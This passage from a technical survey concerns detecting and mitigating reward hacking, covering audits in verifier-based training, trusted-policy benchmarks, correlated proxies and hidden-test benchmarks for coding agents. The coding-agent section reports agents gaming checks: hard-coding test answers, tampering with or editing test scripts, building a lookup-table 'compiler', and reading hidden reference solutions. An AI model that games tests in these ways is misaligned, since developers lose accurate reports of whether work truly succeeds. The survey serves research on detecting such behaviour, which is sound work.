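| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Fell throughout |

The rejected responses also matter. With the initial error share fixed at 0.3, changing only their features could make correctness fall early, fall late or not fall at all.

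Correct answers can become more common even as the error share among accepted answers grows. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the error share rises from 20% to 30%, correct answers increase from 48% to 56% of the total. If the error share instead reaches 50%, correct answers fall to 40%, which is reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it.

The formula explains how hacking develops, but a developer can't use it to detect hacking, because computing s_G and s_H requires knowing which accepted answers are correct. Computing them therefore requires an oracle, just as computing the regret gap does.

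### Using audits to correct the training

An audit reveals c for one accepted answer. In the ten-answer example, each audit halves the number of compatible assignments, so the first reduces it from 1,024 to 512. A real model can produce far too many answers to audit them all. Moya and colleagues therefore use audits to estimate which parameter changes would make accepted errors rarer.

The method computes the gradient of the probability of the audited errors, which is the direction that would raise that probability fastest. It then adds a step in the opposite direction of this gradient to the ordinary update. The number λ sets the strength of the step. Because answers share parameters, the step can also suppress correct answers that resemble the errors. In one bandit experiment, it initially lowered the probability of both the errors and the correct answers.

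Projected audit correction removes the part of the push that would change the acceptance probability p. Suppose the model has two parameters, the reward gradient is (1, 0) and the gradient of the audited errors is (3, 4). The projection drops the 3, which lies along the reward gradient, and leaves a push along (0, −4). To a first approximation, the correction does not change p. Since p = p_G + p_H, any probability it removes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

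Suppose the next ordinary update would raise accepted errors by 3 percentage points and lower correct answers by 1. If a correction shifts 4 points from accepted errors to correct answers, errors instead fall by 1 point and correct answers rise by 3, while acceptance still rises by 2. If the correction shifts only 2 points, errors still rise.

Theorem 5.1 in the paper states when this works over a stretch of training. If D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors and κ is a lower limit on how effective the correction is, the error share at time t satisfies

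q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

The effect of the initial error share shrinks toward zero, and the bound approaches D/(4λκ). This limit is 10% when D = 0.4 and λκ = 1, so the theorem does not rule out some errors persisting for as long as the pressure does.

The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces. A developer who knew all of these errors could simply make the verifier reject them. And if they skipped the projection and set λ to 1, subtracting the error gradient from the reward gradient would leave exactly the gradient of correctness, so they would be training on the true objective. The theorem therefore shows that selective control, which is impossible with the verifier alone, becomes possible with enough correct information, but it does not show that an affordable number of audits would provide enough.

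Partial audits can work if the audited errors are representative, so that correcting them also moves the model away from the unaudited errors. If the audits have found only hard-coded outputs and the model has also learned to disable tests, correcting the hard-coded outputs may not reduce how often it disables tests.

Choosing which accepted answers to audit at random helps. If every accepted answer has a 25% chance of an audit, the developer can count each error found four times, and the estimated gradient will be right on average. The estimate from any single batch can still point in the wrong direction, and estimates get noisier as audits become rarer. The guarantee doesn't cover answers that have no chance of being audited.

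Moya and colleagues also assume that the audit labels are exact and that the verifier accepts all correct answers. If a verifier rejects some correct answers, training can eliminate those answers, and total correctness may fall even while the correction reduces accepted errors.

### The language-model test

The theory describes smooth training with exact gradients. To test whether it holds in ordinary training, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model, on an artificial task. Each prompt contained six digits and a rule for replacing each one. If the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, for example, the input 121122 becomes 122112122121. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one mistake before them, so a model that copied the hint got full reward for a wrong answer.

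The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, so it already knew how to hack. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 320 responses in total, and repeated this with five random seeds. These are the averages on test prompts:

| Training | Share of accepted answers audited | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
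| Ordinary | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | Half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without projection | All | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Correction without projection | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

A developer who saw only acceptance could not have told the ordinary run from the corrected ones. The audits made it possible to tell them apart, and they were few, averaging 72 per run at the quarter rate compared with about 293 at the full rate.

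The projection helped less than the theory might suggest, as final correctness was at least as high without it. It did help earlier in training. After five rounds with full audits, correctness was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

The setting was also unusually favourable to audits. The researchers had taught the model one way to hack, copying the hint, and it was already common when reinforcement learning began, so auditing a few copied hints revealed a good deal about the rest. The same number of audits would reveal much less about a model with several rare hacks. A program could also compute every correct answer, so the audits took almost no effort and were never wrong.

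### An earlier proof about corrupted rewards

Pairing two worlds that look the same is an older method of proof. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applied it to an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each that may differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

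The proof pairs each such world with a mirror world. A state with a true reward of 0.8 in the original has a true reward of 0.2 in the mirror world, and the corruption changes so that the observed reward stays the same. An agent cannot tell which world it is in, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects 80 units of true reward over 100 steps in one world, it collects 20 in the other.

An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew which world it was in. Everitt and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem, which states that if no form of corruption can be ruled out, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, the robot may suspect that the shower reward is false and bake cakes instead, but the cake reward could be the false one.

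Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because allowing every possible corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict an inflated reward in a corrupt state. They propose letting the agent also learn about a state's reward while it is in other states.

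Suppose at most k states are corrupt. The agent can then learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2k states. With k = 1 and three observing states, at least two reports are correct, so the majority report gives the true reward. The safe state might be a laboratory where a supervisor carefully evaluates situations that the agent describes. In RLVR, this evaluation corresponds to an audit.

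The majority vote resembles the pseudo-oracles of software testing, but it assumes an explicit limit on how many versions can be wrong. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption natural for faulty sensors, which fail in particular places, but less suitable for human evaluators with a systematic bias.

Another remedy requires no cross-checks. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the highest. If corrupt states are rare and good ones plentiful, it will probably choose a good one. In a small grid world with four good tiles and one corrupt tile, a standard learning method achieved an average observed reward of 0.924 but a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent had an observed reward of 0.915 and a true reward of 0.765. With only one good tile, the quantilising agent's true reward dropped to 0.049.

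This protects against bad options without detecting them, but only while they are scarce among the high-scoring ones. A pass-or-fail verifier gives every accepted answer the same top score, so a random pick from a model's accepted answers is wrong with probability q. Ordinary training pushed q to about 98% in the digit task.

### Before the decisive fact appears

Sometimes the missing information arrives late. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of tasks for AI agents that differ in a single fact, such as a line in a policy, which determines whether the agent may take a certain action. Until the agent reads that fact, the two versions are identical in distribution, so no monitor can tell them apart better than chance. This observability bound applies equally to a monitor with access to the agent's internal activations.

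In the experiments, AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51 before the decisive fact appeared. A monitor of internal activations reached 0.58 once the agent had read the fact, and 0.94 just before the agent acted. A better monitor would not have helped at the early stage, but waiting a few steps made detection feasible. Waiting doesn't help in the setting that Moya and colleagues analyse, because the verifier never adds the decisive fact to the record.

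### What gets around the proof

The proof treats prompts and answers as strings with no meaning, so C_R includes absurd assignments, such as one in which 2 + 2 = 5 is correct because a faulty verifier accepted it. In the digit task, the prompts contained the replacement rules, so anyone who could apply them could have found every accepted error by reading the record. Such a reader's understanding of the task rules out every assignment except the true one. Moya and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their claim to methods that observe only the training record and must work under every compatible assignment.

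The result is arguably almost trivial, because correctness never enters the training process and so leaves no mark there. The proof is still useful for examining detectors that do work. Each of them must exclude some assignments, and a developer can ask what justifies the exclusion and whether it still holds.

Knowledge of what hacks look like is one such justification. Suppose earlier audits found that 90% of accepted answers with hard-coded outputs were wrong, compared with 5% of other accepted answers. If hard-coded outputs rise from 2% to 60% of accepted answers during training, the estimated share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from about 7% to 56%, which justifies an alarm. This estimate combines the frequency of hard-coded outputs in the training record with error rates that only the audits provide.

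Such a monitor can succeed without the guarantee under every assignment that the proof requires. It fails if the 90% no longer applies, which the record would also not show. This could happen because a lookup table is a legitimate solution to the new tasks, or because the model has found a hack that resembles ordinary code.

Audits are the most direct way around the proof, though how many a deployed system needs is a separate problem. A partial specification can also rule out some assignments, just as the sine relation rules out some faulty programs without giving the right answer. A second verifier can do the same if the developer has good reason to believe that it accepts all correct answers, because any answer it rejects must then be wrong. Known error rates can also support a correction, but only with an assumption about how the verifier's mistakes are distributed. As the ten-answer example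 showed, the number of errors alone does not determine which answers are wrong.

Access to the model's parameters alone does not get around the proof, because the training record already includes them. Anyone using a monitor that reads the model's internal activations needs a reason to think those activations track correctness. A separate impossibility result concerns extracting a model's latent knowledge.

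The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model helps limit accepted errors only if that model is trusted. Moya and colleagues show that the probability of accepted errors can differ from the starting model's by at most √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence between the two models. With K = 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points, so if the starting model produces accepted errors 1% of the time, the trained model produces them at most 11% of the time. The developer can compute K from the record, but someone has to check the starting model's answers to establish the 1%.

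## Comparing an agent with a trusted policy or mentor

A trusted model can help detect misbehaviour as well as limit how far training moves. If people have already judged one agent's behaviour acceptable, a developer can compare a new agent with it and treat large differences as a warning. The comparison itself requires neither the true reward nor the proxy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that hacking can appear with very little notice, and then made an early attempt to turn this idea into a benchmark.

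### The car that never merges

The main example is a simulated highway. An AI policy controls a car on the on-ramp, and a model of human driving controls the others. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small policy networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones learn to stop the car on the ramp.

Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten drive at 25 metres per second. If it stops, nine drive at 30 and one at 0, so the proxy, average speed, rises to 27 even though the passengers in the stopped car never reach their destination.

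Pan and colleagues trained policies of very different sizes on nine faulty proxy rewards across four environments. For four of the proxies, the true reward fell sharply once the network passed a certain size, a change they call a phase transition. A developer who tested small models and extrapolated the trend would have missed it. Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have helped much either, because the correlation was positive in most cases, even for policies that hacked the proxy.

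### Polynomaly step by step

The benchmark, Polynomaly, gives a detector a trusted policy and an unknown one. The detector must decide whether the unknown policy is acceptable or problematic without seeing its true reward. The baseline detectors that Pan and colleagues supplied work like this:

1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, 5 times for traffic and 32 times for a simulated pandemic in which the policy sets social-distancing rules.
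2. At regular intervals, record the probability that the unknown policy gives to each action. Call this distribution P. Then compute the distribution Q that the trusted policy would give in the same state.
3. Measure the distance between P and Q.
4. Combine the distances into one anomaly score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

One distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

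JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The other is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define for a list of actions a as

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))².

(Many textbooks take the square root of this.) Both are zero when the policies agree.

Suppose the car can only merge or wait. The trusted policy merges with probability 0.9 and the unknown policy with probability 0.1. Their average is 0.5 for each action, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.1 ln 0.2 + 0.9 ln 1.8, or about 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69. The Hellinger distance is (0.949 − 0.316)², which is 0.4 out of a maximum of 1. If the unknown policy merged with probability 0.8 instead, both values would be about 0.01.

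The choice between mean and range matters because hacks differ in how long they last. A traffic run gives 27 readings. If 26 of them are 0.01 and one is 0.4, the mean is only 0.02 but the range is 0.39. If all 27 are 0.4, the mean is 0.4 and the range is zero.

The benchmark has five tasks with 74 policies, of which 38 are problematic. These are the AUROCs:

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
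|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights in the proxy | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights in the proxy | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. On the third task, the one with the car that never merges, both mean-based detectors do little better than chance. The samples are also small. The first task has only 21 pairs of one good and one bad policy, so ranking a single pair differently moves the AUROC by almost five points.

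Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. On the first task all three detectors score 0.824, the same as a detector that flagged all ten policies would.

These detectors run without the true reward, but nearly every other part of the evaluation relies on it. Pan and colleagues picked small and medium-sized models as trusted policies because they had measured the true reward of such models and found it reasonable. One author then labelled each unknown policy by comparing its true reward with that of the others. The benchmark leaves out policies with an ambiguous label, which were probably the hardest to judge. The best F-1 scores also use thresholds chosen with these labels. A developer without labels could compute all three anomaly scores but would not know that the range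 works best for the pandemic and the mean for the bottleneck.

### Why distance confuses improvement with hacking

Polynomaly's trusted policies are acceptable but not the best possible, so a better policy must also differ from them. Suppose the trusted policy merges into a safe gap only 10% of the time. A better driver who merges 90% of the time is at a Hellinger distance of 0.4 from it, the same as the car that blocked the ramp. The distance measures only how much the behaviour changed, so it can't show whether the change was good.

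In blood glucose control, whether giving more insulin counts as misaligned depends on the true objective. Pan and colleagues used a simulator of diabetes patients in which the proxy was health risk and the true reward was the patient's expected costs. Larger models gave more insulin and so counted as misaligned. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used a glucose simulator with the roles reversed, so that health was the true objective and saving money on insulin was the hack. A detector that measures distance from a trusted policy would treat giving more insulin and giving less alike, and its output would not show which objective the designers intended.

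Hacks can also involve actions close to the trusted policy's, so comparing actions state by state can miss them. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step, but the small differences accumulated until typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range.

Comparing actions in the states that the unknown policy reaches has another weakness. People approved the trusted policy for what it does in ordinary situations. If a hack leads to an unusual state, the comparison relies on what the trusted policy would do in a situation where nobody has checked it.

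### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a trusted policy, which they call the base policy. They start from how designers choose proxies. For example, average speed seems a sensible measure of traffic flow because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition uses the base policy's true reward as a fixed threshold, whereas Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability compares any two policies.

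The definition leads to a guarantee. Let G_proxy and G_true be the new policy's gains over the base policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

G_true ≥ (1/r) × (G_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Here χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over combinations of state and action. It equals the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's for each combination, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. Because it covers the states a policy reaches as well as its actions, it detects the drift in glucose levels that a step-by-step comparison misses.

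If r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1.5 and χ² = 4, the penalty is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the true reward has risen by at least 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. With χ² = 9, the penalty is 1.8 and the lower limit is about −0.38, so the formula can't rule out that the policy is hacking, though it doesn't show that it is.

The correlation r is the only term on the right-hand side that a developer can't estimate without the true reward. Audits could provide r more easily than the angle in the early-stopping rule, because r concerns only situations that the base policy already reaches. But an error in r can invalidate the guarantee of improvement. If the real correlation in the first example is 0.6, the lower limit falls from 0.38 to −0.17.

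The guarantee also assumes that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be for behaviour the base policy never shows, which would include a truly novel hack.

Laidlaw and colleagues used their result to train policies with a penalty on χ². The table gives the true reward in two of their simulations, where higher is better. The glucose figures are in thousands.

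| Policy | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Best penalty on differences in actions | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Best penalty on differences in states or state-action pairs | −47.6 | −10.24 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The penalty on states and state-action pairs prevented hacking in both cases, but in the pandemic case it also prevented most of the available improvement. These results are for the best penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified using the true reward. Liu and colleagues call this infeasible in practice. They instead train the policy for the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation r with the proxy, and select r by the policy's worst-case score. This removes the true reward from the tuning, but they concede that nobody has a principled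 way to choose r.

### Replacing the trusted policy with clean data

Sometimes no penalty weight ranks a real improvement above both the trusted policy and a hack. Suppose the trusted policy earns a proxy reward of 10, a real improvement earns 20 at a distance of 4 from it, and a hack earns 100 at a distance of 5. The improvement beats the trusted policy only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 2.5, but it beats the hack only if the penalty is above 80.

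Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for a workable weight in four small grid worlds. In one of them, no weight worked in any of ten runs, whichever distance measure they used. Their own method, MCVL, examines each new experience before the agent learns from it and does not use a safe reference policy.

In one grid world the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 points each time the agent steps on it. Stepping on it repeatedly pushes the box down. When the agent first receives the 5 points, MCVL makes two copies of the agent and trains one with this experience and one without. It then scores both copies using the agent's current estimate of what behaviour is worth, held fixed during the comparison. The copy that learned about the faulty cell neglects the box and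 scores lower, so MCVL discards the experience. In a version where collecting the 5 points did not interfere with the box, MCVL accepted every experience.

Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, although training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. If the estimate is always within ε of the true value, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. However, a developer can't measure ε without the true reward.

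MCVL takes the estimate from a seed set of experience with no hacking in it. (Work on measurement tampering relies on something similar, a training set of measurements known to be trustworthy.) For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected the seed data in copies of the environment with the hack removed, so they had to know what the hack was. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely triggered the faulty sensors.

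The clean data may account for much of this result. Agents trained on a reward model that was fitted mainly to the seed data and then frozen, with no check on new experiences, matched the agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. They failed where the reward model contained errors, most seriously in a task where the agent's punishment depended on whether a supervisor was present.

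MCVL cannot correct for seed data that already reward the wrong thing. In Opryshko and colleagues' racing boat example, if the estimate assigns value to power-ups, MCVL will accept experiences that teach the boat to circle for them. In another task, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and MCVL worked only because the researchers gave it a model of the world that tracked the tomatoes' real condition.

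### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

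A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in a new environment but its behaviour there still looks goal-directed. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if an agent pursuing some reward would be more likely to produce it than a policy with no goal. This part of the definition does not need the true reward.

The probability that an agent is goal-directed also can't distinguish a good agent from a misgeneralising one. In a grid world small enough for exact calculation, this probability was 0.9999 both for a policy that found the goal wherever it was and for one that went to where the goal used to be. It was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. Only the reward separates the first two policies, so the standard definition depends on an oracle in the same way as the regret gap.

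Unlike a reward-hacking agent, which scores well on the training reward, a misgeneralising agent scores badly on it once conditions change. A developer who can still compute that reward after release will see the failure, though perhaps only after it has done damage. The agent's behaviour during training may show no sign of the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that two goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere.

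More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a small share may not always be enough. If 1% of levels distinguish the coin from the end of the level, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 1% of the available reward, and imperfect training may not correct this. They propose training with an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. They prove that an agent trained to do nearly as well as possible against a perfect adversary will not misgeneralise within the range of levels available.

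This solution requires a reliable true reward in the levels where the two goals call for different behaviour, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there. It also requires that such levels be available before release. For cases where they aren't, the researchers point to another approach, in which the agent asks for help.

### Asking a mentor

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the misgeneralising CoinRun agent hand control to a mentor for one step whenever a situation seemed unfamiliar. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. It stood in for a human supervisor who knows what to do, so its actions supplied information about the true objective.

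The agent first used its own uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. For instance, it asked when the probability of its most probable action fell below a threshold. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training, without using information about the test levels. Over 1,000 test levels, asking for help always beat not asking, even when the agent asked rarely.

But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. When the threshold was set so that 20% of training steps fell below it, the agent also asked on about 20% of steps in the new levels, so this measure barely distinguished the new levels from familiar ones.

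Trinh and colleagues next tried an anomaly detector, which learns what training observations look like and scores how far a new one is from them. It barely improved on the agent's uncertainty when given the raw images, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when given the agent's internal representation. Yet asking for help at random moments worked as well as the anomaly detector and clearly better than the methods based on uncertainty.

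Random asking probably works because it happens early enough. If an agent asks on 10% of steps and the coin is nearby for 20 steps, it has about an 88% chance of asking at least once in that time, calculated as for random audits. An agent that waits until it reaches the wall to ask would ask no questions in that time. Unlike an audit, a question also lets the mentor correct the agent before the episode ends.

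To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when to request help, this time on the test levels. Both did much better than requesting help at random. The policy given the raw image requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal representation requested help more often when the coin was absent, and mostly near ledges, where coins often happened to be.

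As an explanation, Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. In training, the agent could earn full reward by running right, so it did not need to detect the coin. Langosco and colleagues had similarly found that the coin's presence made no discernible difference in the part of their agent that estimates future reward. A monitor that checks the agent's representations for unfamiliarity cannot react to something the agent never learned to represent.

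A monitor that saw more of the scene would still need to tell which novelties matter. A new background and a misplaced coin are both unfamiliar, but only the coin requires a different action. The policy that learned to ask about coins learned this from the true reward on the test levels. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, describes the resulting problem of choosing a method. A developer must predict how well a method will perform in the new conditions without access to the expert or the test tasks.

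Unfamiliarity is also the wrong signal for detecting a hack that the agent learned in training. By the end of its training, the racing boat had circled for power-ups so many times that the circling was familiar, and an agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations would not ask.

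## Hidden tests for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has a working program. Developers usually judge the program by running tests on it. They can show the agent some of the tests and hide the rest. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones looks like a hack. This method needs no trusted policy or mentor, but somebody has to write the hidden tests, each of which is a small piece of R* for that task.

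### How the comparison works

Suppose an agent has to write the leap-year function. It sees three tests, which expect "false" for 1900 and 2023 and "true" for 2024. The developer holds back three more, which expect "true" for 2000 and 2028 and "false" for 2025. The table shows how four possible programs would do.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
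| Looks up the three visible years and returns "false" for all others | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Checks divisibility by 100 but forgets the 400-year rule | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Checks only divisibility by 4, with an exception for 1900 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The lookup table is a plain hack, and it fails the hidden tests. The program without the 400-year rule also fails them, but that omission could easily be an honest mistake. The last program hard-codes the answer to a visible test and gets 2100 wrong, yet it passes every visible and hidden test.

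*Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how hacking emerges in training, warns that passing the visible tests but failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. It therefore relies on a monitor, which sees the code and both sets of tests, to decide whether hacking occurred.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents' pass rates on visible and hidden tests across 30 large tasks, from a reader for JSON data files to an operating system kernel. Each visible test checks one feature. The hidden tests combine features but require nothing beyond the written specification. *SpecBench* defines the reward hacking gap as the difference between the two pass rates.

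One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the lookup table version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

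Most of the gaps had more ordinary causes. In one database program, the agent wrote separate pieces of code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces could not share information when a query needed several of them. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate, although it counts as hacking under their gap measure. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to know whether the agent is cheating, though hardly to a customer who needs a working database.

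### What hidden tests caught and missed

*EvilGenie*, first published in November 2025, allows a direct check on the method's errors because people reviewed the cases it flagged. The benchmark uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. The agent gets ten minutes in a folder that contains the problem, an empty solution file, a file of test cases with their answers, and the script that runs them. It can read and edit all four. The researchers remove 30% of the test cases beforehand, up to ten, without telling the agent.

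The study tested three commercial agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It checked whether each solution passed the hidden tests, looked for edits to the test files, and had language-model judges read the problem and the code.

Hacking was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. Codex hard-coded answers once and Claude Code three times, and Gemini tampered with the test script once. The other nine problems had tests that contradicted the problem statement or rejected valid answers. On these nine, Codex hard-coded answers to four, Claude Code to three and Gemini to two.

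Across all the problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. The reviewers judged seven to be hacks. Three more were heuristics, such as a program that solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for large ones. The remaining four were honest attempts, three of them too slow and one missing an edge case. Each honest attempt failed only one hidden test, so a developer could reduce false alarms by requiring two failures, at the risk of missing hacks that fail only one.

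Another seven confirmed hacks in the benchmark's results did not fit the pattern. Four of them passed every test, visible and hidden. Three of those four were on the problems with faulty tests. In the fourth, Gemini had removed a time limit from the test script, but its program was correct and would have passed the original script.

The other three hacks failed even the visible tests. Claude Code had hard-coded the answers to a few test cases and got others wrong, so the test results alone looked like an ordinary failure. A study that examines only programs that pass every visible test will miss such attempts.

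*Countdown-Code* measures hacking as a share of the programs that pass the visible tests. It excludes programs that fail because they have earned no reward, and because including them would give a model too weak to pass any test a hacking rate of zero. Including or excluding failed programs can each be reasonable, since the two rates measure different things. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on a small coding agent, separately records whether a hack was present and whether it could have been effective. For example, an agent that weakens a hidden test has attempted a hack, but the attempt is ineffective if the grading software restores the test file before running it. Both measures matter to a developer who is worried about what the agent will do next.

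The other detectors in *EvilGenie* also made errors. The check for edited files flagged Gemini for deleting the test script on several problems, but Gemini had already solved them each time and was apparently tidying up. GPT-5 did better as a judge, with one false alarm and no known misses on the Codex and Claude Code solutions to problems with sound tests. However, the reviewers looked mainly at flagged programs, and contest solutions are short, which makes hard-coded answers easier to spot than in a large project.

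### Truth by construction

Reviewers are slow and can disagree about what counts as a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the need for them by giving agents tests that no correct program can pass. In one task, the right answer for one input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. A second version of the benchmark keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written specification, to stop if the tests conflict with it, and not to edit the tests, so an agent that passes must have broken the instructions.

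A language model made these changes, so Zhong and colleagues had to check them. For the tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, they ran the altered tests on both the project's own fix and the unrepaired code. If either passed, the task was not impossible, and they removed it. The check eliminated 8.8% of the tasks with a single altered answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. They could not do this for the LiveCodeBench tasks because those had no reference solutions.

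GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the altered contest problems. Some agents edited the tests, and others recognised the test input and returned whatever the test expected. When two tests required the same value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created a type of object that equals any string.

These passes certainly violate the instructions, but *EvilGenie* objects that in many of them the agent corrects a wrong test, which a user might welcome. The rates also depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. On the contest problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%.

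Researchers can also plant a shortcut and record which agents take it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026) does this in text games by hiding a file with the answer near the game or planting a bug in the rules. One such bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Every action goes through the researchers' software, so a program can tell exactly when an agent opens the file or uses the bug. Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 34.8% for planted bugs and 12.7% for answer files. In a series of Wordle games with memory carried over, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again.

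*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 realistic coding tasks. Each task's reference solution and tests were in a folder named "admin", with a note explaining their purpose. Given only the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general warning to avoid hacking vulnerabilities reduced the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but raised it to 59.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

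The program can establish with certainty only that the agent opened a file. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them, but the benchmark still recorded a hack. The benchmark also counts any shortcut that the researchers did not plant as honest work. Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on reward hacking, which is correct only if opening the file is always a hack.

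They also ran four recent models on the two older benchmarks. All four hacked between 78% and 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 took the planted shortcuts most often and hacked the impossible tasks least often. A developer therefore can't use a model's hack rate on one benchmark to estimate its rate on a different kind of work.

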